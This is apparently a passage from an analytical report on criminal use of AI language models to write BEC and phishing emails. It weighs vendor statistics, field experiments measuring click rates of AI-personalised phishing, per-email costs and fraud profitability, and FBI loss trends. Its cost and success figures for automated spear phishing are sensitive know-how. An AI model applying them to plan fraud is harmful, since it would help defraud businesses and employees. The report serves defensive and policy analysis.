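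The figures also cover different dates and places. The 14% covers one month and only Barracuda's customers, most of them in countries where English is widely spoken. IC3's figures cover a full year and depend on people knowing about a US reporting service. The FBI's 0.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often criminals use AI to write BEC emails, and the 14% is a poor estimate of how many victims received an AI-written email.

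### Vendor headlines

Security companies have published much larger numbers. The best known comes from SlashNext, the company that tested WormGPT. In 2023 it announced a 1,265% increase in malicious phishing emails and linked the rise to ChatGPT. Its researchers had analysed threats in email, mobile and browser channels from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023, studied criminal forums, and surveyed more than 300 security professionals.

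The 1,265% figure measures the increase in phishing, not AI use. ChatGPT came out near the start of the period, but other changes in late 2022 could also explain the increase. SlashNext could have found more phishing because it gained customers or improved its filters. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext reported an average of 31,000 attacks a day without disclosing how many emails it had examined. The figure is also not specific to BEC, since the release highlights credential phishing, which steals passwords and rose by 967%.

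The number has since appeared in academic work. *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper about using a language model to keep scammers talking, cites a news article with a headline about a report linking ChatGPT to the 1,265% rise.

KnowBe4, which sells email security and staff training, reports in its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) that 82.6% of phishing emails "utilized AI" between 15 September 2024 and 14 February 2025. For 2024 as a whole, it found that 73.8% showed "some use of AI". Its discussion of AI-powered phishing does not define AI use or give a false-alarm rate.

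An email can involve "some use of AI" without AI having written the message. KnowBe4 emphasizes polymorphic campaigns, in which attackers send many nearly identical emails with small changes to the subject line, logo or sender's name. A simple program can make those changes without a language model. In one ransomware attack KnowBe4 examined, the AI-generated text was filler that attackers put inside a malicious attachment to confuse security scanners. Even so, *SoK* (2025), an academic review of AI-written phishing, cites the company for the narrower claim that 82% of phishing emails incorporate language models.

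BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports that 40% of the BEC emails found by the security company VIPRE were AI-generated, and that in some cases AI had probably created the entire message. Alger (2024), in *AI is responsible for 40% of business email compromise (BEC) emails*, dates the finding to the second quarter of 2024. That is almost a year before the month in which Hao and colleagues found at least 14%.

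Both percentages could be right if the Columbia team's detector missed about two thirds of AI-written BEC emails, or if the two companies' customers received very different mail. VIPRE may also have used a looser test. Without VIPRE's false-alarm rate on emails sent before ChatGPT's release, nobody can compare the two percentages directly.

VIPRE's definition of BEC also seems broad. It classed 49% of the spam it detected as BEC, and BetaNews puts the spam total at 226 million emails. That makes about 111 million BEC emails, which must include a lot of crude bulk mail as well as carefully researched payment requests.

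ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) covers a report by the software company Kaseya, which cites "industry research" that found AI content in 83% of phishing emails and 40% of BEC attacks. Those percentages match KnowBe4's and VIPRE's after rounding. If they are the same figures, Kaseya's account of 2025 relies partly on a BEC estimate from mid-2024 and a phishing estimate based on data that ends in February 2025.

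## Whether AI makes the fraud more successful or more profitable

In a field experiment at a German university, recipients were almost three times as likely to click the link in phishing emails personalised by language models as in generic ones. Neither this experiment nor the main earlier ones involved requests for money, so they provide only indirect evidence about BEC. Reported BEC losses have barely grown since 2023.

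A language model could help a BEC criminal in four ways: by improving the wording of a request, tailoring each request to its recipient, making writing faster and cheaper, or letting one criminal hold many conversations at once. Researchers have tested wording and tailoring by counting clicks, and they have measured the time and money that automated writing takes. But they sent each person only one email, so their experiments provide no evidence about conversations.

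### The TU Berlin study

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), led from TU Berlin, tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of another university, TU Braunschweig. The researchers started with only email addresses. A program searched the web for each address, and language models condensed the results into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email. Most of these emails were about university business, such as a conference or a proposed collaboration.

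The search found information on 4,010 people. Of these, 3,310 got an email personalised by AI, and 100 got one written by a senior security researcher, who spent five minutes on research and two on writing for each person. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a password-reset message adapted from the university's own phishing training or a survey invitation that the team picked from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

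| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides those clicks by emails sent.

The two generic emails, one written by AI and one by a human, did about equally well, so AI wording alone brought no visible gain. The comparison is narrow, with only one email of each kind and a different subject in each. The human email was also competently written. A criminal who writes poor German might gain a lot from a model, but the experiment did not test a badly written email.

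The threefold gain probably overstates the effect of personalisation. Most recipients of the generic emails were people on whom the search had found nothing, and they may use email differently from the rest. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information available about them. The AI version got 18 clicks from the 264 people it reached, and the human version got 14 from 283. Personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 or 2.1, depending on which of these groups is used for comparison. The two groups produced only 32 clicks, so neither factor is precise.

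The emails worked least well on people with the longest profiles, who clicked only 6.3% of the time, barely more than similar people who got a generic email. People with short and medium profiles clicked 12.7% and 12.1% of the time, respectively. The team found that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely and used fewer concrete details. A finance director with a long public record may therefore be a harder target for this method than a junior colleague.

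The run cost about $120 for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each, and took 45 seconds per email on one graphics processor. The researchers think a real attacker could do better, because they had warned staff about phishing training a week before it began and used small models that ran on their own hardware. They did arrange for the emails to skip the spam filter, but the university's filters flagged only one of 3,949 when the team tested them.

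### Earlier experiments

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, sent 112 volunteers at a university phishing emails offering a Starbucks gift card. Emails written by GPT-4 had a click rate of 30–44%, compared with 19–28% for ordinary phishing emails and 69–79% for emails people wrote using a psychological method for deceiving readers.

A year later, the gap between AI and human experts had closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a generic email, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person checked and sometimes edited.

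Each group had only about 25 people, so the 12% is three clicks. The true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same message about research jobs, while the AI wrote to each person individually. At Braunschweig, where the human author also researched each target, the human emails did more than twice as well as the AI ones. The results may also differ because the 2024 team used stronger commercial models and its volunteers had told the team their field of work.

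The 54% figure reached a much larger audience through Microsoft. Its annual security report for July 2024 to June 2025, introduced in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), gives a 54% click-through rate for AI-automated phishing, a 4.5-fold increase, next to a statistic on 15.9 billion account-creation attempts. A reader could easily take both for measurements of real attacks. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats the 54% with a 12% baseline and a claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match the ones Heiding and colleagues published in 2024, so their experiment is very probably the source. If so, the click-rate comparison rests on about 50 volunteers who thought they had signed up for a study of targeted marketing.

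The experiment closest to BEC tested phishing emails sent from inside an organisation, as when a criminal has hijacked a colleague's account. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with the security team of a large US university to send such emails to 9,129 employees. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then adjusted the professional's drafts slightly so that the pairs matched in urgency and personal detail.

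When the email seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor, 21.3% clicked on GPT-4's version and 21.7% on the professional's. GPT-4 did better with a notice about solar eclipse glasses, at 10.3% against 6.7%. Fewer than 5% clicked on either version of a job offer from an unfamiliar colleague. The sender and subject made far more difference than who wrote the email. Among 34 people who entered data and later answered a questionnaire, the internal address was the strongest reason for trust.

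### Why a click is not a payment

In the same experiment, 1,052 people clicked but only 463 entered data, so more than half stopped at the next step. Among 202 finance staff, 26 clicked and 11 entered data. BEC fraud is harder to complete because the criminal needs someone with authority to change bank details or release money, and that person may phone the supplier or need a second signature.

Many BEC requests contain no link, so click rates are most relevant to the password-stealing phishing that sometimes precedes them. Even for that phishing, doubling the clicks would double the payments only if the extra people who clicked were as useful to the criminal as the others and their employers' payment checks failed as often.

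### What cheaper writing is worth

A criminal's expected profit on one message is:

*p* × *k* × *V* − *c*

A fraudster breaks even on a message when *p* = *c* / (*k* × *V*), where *p* is the chance that the message leads to a payment, *c* is the cost of the message, *k* is the share the fraudster keeps after recoveries and the money mules' cut, and *V* is the amount requested.

If a fraudster requests $50,000, about the amount in the August 2026 campaign, and keeps all of any payment, he breaks even with one payment in 2,500 messages when each message takes $20 of labour. That labour cost is realistic for careful work. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to research and write to one person by hand, which comes to about $20 at the average US wage they used and about $3 at the Russian one.

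| How the criminal prepares each message | Cost | Payments needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 34 minutes by hand, US wage | $20 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 34 minutes by hand, Russian wage | $3.10 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Automatically, at the Berlin study's cost | $0.03 | 1 in 1.7 million |

If banks recovered half the money on average, the fraudster would need twice as many payments in every row. The costs include only research and writing, not answering replies or finding bank accounts.

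The saving matters most to criminals who want to send many tailored messages. Writing to 100,000 companies by hand would cost $2 million at the US wage, and the criminal would need 40 payments from victims to recover it. With AI, the same campaign costs $3,000. Few criminals could have afforded to do this by hand, so AI makes practical a kind of campaign that was rarely worthwhile before. Czybik and colleagues describe it as a middle ground between bulk mail and carefully prepared attacks. AI saves much less on ordinary bulk mail, because sending one template to a million people was already cheap.

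For a criminal with ten chosen targets, AI cuts the cost from $200 to 30 cents, but that saving is trivial next to a $50,000 payment. The quality of the messages matters more. If manually written requests succeed 1% of the time and automated ones 0.4%, roughly the gap in clicks at Braunschweig, ten manual requests would bring in $5,000 on average and ten automated ones $2,000. The criminal would do better to write the messages himself, or to have a model draft them and spend a few minutes on each.

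The claim of a 50-fold rise in profit comes from a similar calculation about ordinary phishing. In the case most favourable to phishers, Heiding and colleagues estimated that automated phishing earned $338.60 an hour, compared with $6.10 for an expert working by hand. The click rates were nearly the same, so almost all of the difference comes from assuming that each email takes one minute of human time with automation and 30 without it. They set the income per victim at $136. They had no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to money, so they borrowed rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from legitimate online marketing.

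They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that this probably makes phishing look too profitable. In BEC, most of the work happens during that time. After adding $16,120 for building the tool, they found that a phisher would need between 2,859 and 54,123 targets to break even, depending on the share of clicks that made money. Those numbers fit mass phishing better than fraud aimed at a few large invoices.

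### Conversations and bank accounts

Holding many conversations at once could matter more to BEC than writing first emails with less effort, because finance staff ask questions before they pay. The FBI says that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of apparently different conversations quickly, but it does not measure how much this earns them. Some forum members in the Cambridge study also handled more victims at once with AI. A test for BEC would have to compare how many exchanges a fraudster can manage with and without a model, and how often finance staff recognize the replies as fraudulent.

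A criminal can collect only as much money as his mule accounts can receive, however many victims agree to pay. Suppose his accounts can take ten payments of $50,000 a month before banks close them. An eleventh victim would add nothing to his income. If he was already filling the accounts without AI, a model would save him some work, but his takings would stay at $500,000. If he was using only half that capacity because he lacked victims, AI could double his income.

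Using the same account for several victims is risky, as the Portland case showed. The FBI also asks banks to freeze money that has moved to a second account.

### Reported losses from 2023 to 2025

If AI had made BEC several times more profitable, some of the increase should appear in victims' losses. The FBI figures show little growth.

| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Share of all IC3 losses | Average loss |
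|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | 24% | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | 17% | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 15% | $123,000 |

BEC losses rose by 3% over the two years, while losses from all crimes reported to IC3 rose by 67%, so BEC's share of the total fell. Losses from investment fraud rose from $4.57 billion to $8.65 billion, which accounts for about half of the total increase.

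BEC losses rose by 10% in 2025, or $276 million. About two thirds of the increase came from complainants aged 60 or over. Some of them may have been home buyers, but the FBI does not break the figure down further. Complaints of phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a large increase in more convincing phishing, unless people have stopped reporting it or no longer notice it.

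A sceptical explanation is that payment checks and the supply of mule accounts, rather than writing ability, limited how much BEC criminals could steal. On this view, established criminals already wrote well enough, so AI saves them time without adding much to how much they steal.

This reading is strong evidence against a very large uplift but not against a modest one. Suppose AI wrote 14% of BEC requests in 2025, the minimum estimate from Hao and colleagues, and each was twice as likely to succeed as a human-written one. If the total number of requests stayed the same, losses would be 14% higher than without AI. Reported losses fell by 6% in one year and rose by 10% in the next, so an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed. If AI requests were ten times as likely to succeed, losses would more than double, which would be hard to miss.

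Better defences could have hidden some of AI's benefit to criminals. Nacha reported that BEC attempts rose sharply in 2025. If filters, staff and banks stopped most of the additional attempts, losses would stay fairly flat even as criminals became more productive. But defences would have had to improve almost exactly as fast as the attacks to hide a large effect for two years.

Under-reporting is a weaker reply because it distorts the trend only if the share of victims who report has changed. For real losses to have doubled since 2023 while reported losses rose by 3%, that share would have had to fall by nearly half, yet BEC complaints rose by 15% over the same period.

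Nobody can observe what losses would have been without AI, either. They might have fallen as companies tightened their payment checks, in which case a flat total would hide what criminals gained from AI. AI may also have drawn some criminals away from BEC and into investment fraud, which depends on long conversations with many victims. The FBI's figures are consistent with both possibilities but can't be used to measure either.

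The most convincing reply is that fraudsters adopted AI late. The share of BEC emails written with AI was still climbing in April 2025, so losses in 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of what widespread use would do. The 10% rise in 2025 fits this explanation, but a rise of that size could have many causes. The FBI released its 2025 figures on 6 April 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If it follows the same schedule, it will release the 2026 totals in spring 2027.
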